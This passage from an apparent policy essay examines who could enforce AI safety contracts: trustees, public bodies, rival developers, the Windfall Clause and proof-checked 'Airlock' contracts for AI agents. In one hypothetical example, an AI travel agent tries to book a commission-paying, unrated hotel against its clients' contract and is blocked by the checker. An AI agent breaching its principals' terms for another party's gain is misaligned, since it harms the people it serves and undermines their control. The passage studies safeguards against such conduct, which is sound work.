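The contract should also forbid the trustee from accepting payment for a waiver. In the promisee's inequality, this would reduce both C, the cost of enforcing, and W, the developer's concession, to zero. The trustee would then have no financial reason to waive the terms, but it would also have little reason to enforce them. It would need a legal duty to do so, and somebody other than the developer would need the power to replace the trustee.

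Such a trustee might become too cautious. Suppose a release is worth $500 million to its developer and adds a 0.04% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $400 million, so the release does more good than harm if the developer's gain isn't just taken from its rivals. A trustee who would be blamed for a catastrophe but not for a delay might still block it. Letting the trustee waive the term if it publishes its reasons and takes no payment would reduce this problem.

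The safety contract should also be separate from any loan, so that the developer can't end it by repaying early, as IFC's borrower did at Mundra. The trustee's rights could last as long as the developer keeps releasing models.

### A public body

A public body has more money and legal power than a trustee, and it can represent people who never agreed to share the cost. Attorneys general already do this under OpenAI's 2025 commitments. But there is good reason not to choose an agency that buys the model, since the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove its limits on how the model could be used.

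Lawmakers could also copy the EU's method by making an enforceable safety contract a condition of something developers need, such as a large government order or permission to build a data centre. The developer and its customer could still drop the safety terms, but they would lose the benefit.

A public body would need regular evidence. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require big AI developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. That is probably too infrequent for developers that release models more often, so the evaluators would also have to test each major model before release. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, the evaluators will have some reason to please them. The Accord's brands paid for inspections too, but the unions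 had an equal say in choosing the inspector.

### A rival developer

A competing developer might enforce the terms well because it would understand the tests, could afford lawyers, and might want to catch a rival's mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic considered a similar arrangement in 2026.

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks, and 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarizes the proposed terms in Chinese. The companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and dangers in each other's models. Each would get access to the other's released models, but not its unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

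The evidence about how the talks ended is weaker. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays an account from The AI Daily Brief that the deal reached the contract stage and "was abandoned for unknown reasons". Ehsan suggests the companies may have feared exposing their weaknesses or letting a competitor use a model's answers to train a cheaper copy. Both fears are plausible, but neither company is known to have given either as its reason.

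Liability could also have put them off. Elon Musk, who supports a similar idea, said a developer's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised an alarm. A written warning would help injured people prove that the developer knew about the danger, which makes rival testing unattractive to the developer even though it is valuable to the public.

The agreement wouldn't have stopped a dangerous release, because it covered only models that were already public. Even a stronger version might not have protected outsiders. Suppose a release would earn one developer $500 million and cost its rival $300 million in lost customers. If the rival had the right to block the release, it might waive that right for $400 million, which would leave both companies better off. If each could block the other's release, they might agree to allow both.

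A rival also has an incentive to block the release of a safe model. In the example, doing so could save it up to $300 million. It would be safer to let rivals look for problems and have an independent evaluator decide whether to block the release.

An agreement between rivals also carries some legal risk. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, argued that year that the three largest developers could coordinate on safety without an antitrust exemption, as airlines have long done (IT之家, *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施*, 2026). His argument is probably stronger for shared testing than for a contract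 that lets one competitor delay another's product.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also discussed creating a standards body for the industry, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Such a body could do the inspector's job. But if only developers had seats on it, they could relax the rules whenever they all wanted to, which the brands couldn't do under the Accord.

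### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a contract meant to benefit everyone. AI developers would promise to give away a large share of any profits on the scale of 1% of the world's economic output, which would now be more than $1 trillion a year.

A promise like this is cheap to make early. If a developer sees a 1% chance of ever owing $200 billion, the promise has an expected cost of $2 billion. Once the profits arrive, the developer will have a strong reason to avoid paying. It might move the profits to another company or dispute how to measure them.

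But a foundation due to receive the $200 billion would have an excellent reason to sue for it and could easily pay its lawyers from the proceeds. The Windfall Clause is therefore much easier to enforce than a safety term, because enforcing a safety term brings in no money.

The foundation could still agree to sell its rights. OpenAI's nonprofit had a similar claim to profits above the investors' caps, and exchanged it for shares in the 2025 restructuring. To prevent such a sale, the contract could require a court or a second trustee to consent to any change.

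The clause also does nothing to stop a dangerous release. It shares the profits if AI makes a developer extremely rich, and a catastrophe might leave none to share. It might even weaken caution, because a foundation expecting $200 billion would benefit from the developer's success.

### Contracts that software enforces

Promisees may choose not to enforce their rights, and software could perhaps remove that choice. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to do this for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as booking hotels or making payments.

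The two sides write their agreement in a formal language. Before each action, the agent must give a mathematical proof that the action complies with the agreement. A separate program, called the Airlock, checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The contract sets a budget of €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no rating. The agent can't prove that the booking is allowed, so the Airlock rejects it. When the agent asks for a rating, the hotel gets a 5, so the agent still can't book it. The family doesn't have to notice the attempt or sue anyone.

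This guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious, as long as the Airlock works and the contract describes the outside world accurately. But it protects only what the contract mentions, so the Airlock would still approve the family's trip if it harmed somebody else.

Ciliberto and colleagues warn that an agreement "may serve its parties while harming others", and that reliable commitments can make threats and harmful cooperation more effective. They suggest that some contracts might need extra approval or disclosure before anyone can use an Airlock. Somebody would still have to represent outsiders when the parties write the contract and if they later want to replace it with a weaker one.

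### Would developers sign?

A developer might object to the cost. The direct expense is modest for a large company, as the $20 million fund shows, but delays could be very expensive, and a startup might struggle to afford either. The Accord charged brands according to how much they bought in Bangladesh, and an AI contract could similarly charge developers according to their revenue or spending on computing.

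Developers would also worry about nuisance suits. If anyone could block a release, somebody would probably challenge every release, perhaps hoping to be paid to drop the challenge. This is a strong argument against giving that power to each member of the public, but a much weaker one against giving it to a single trustee who can't accept money. The unions are known to have brought only two arbitrations against about 220 brands, and they had to go through the steering committee first.

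The most serious objection is that developers may refuse to promise anything. Before the Rana Plaza collapse, labour groups had spent years trying to get brands to sign a similar agreement. Gap helped to negotiate it but announced in October 2012 that it would monitor its own factories instead, according to the labour-rights group Clean Clothes Campaign. Forty brands signed only after Rana Plaza collapsed six months later. Gap, Wal-Mart and other North American retailers instead set up a separate programme, which labour groups criticised for lacking legally binding commitments to pay for improvements.

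With AI, waiting for a disaster could be far worse. A better time to ask a developer to sign is when it needs something, as OpenAI did when it wanted two attorneys general to accept its restructuring, and as Anthropic did when it wanted Fable 5 back on sale. Developers may also be more willing to sign if their competitors do. The Accord let more brands join over time, and the EU clauses include an optional term that lets new companies join an existing contract.

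A law could require developers to sign such contracts, but developers who wrote their own terms would have strong reason to promise very little. The EU avoids this problem in data protection by fixing the wording. Fixed wording would suit AI less well, because a safety test that is demanding today may be useless for next year's models. Under the Accord, an independent inspector decided which repairs each factory needed. An AI contract could similarly let an independent evaluator update the tests.
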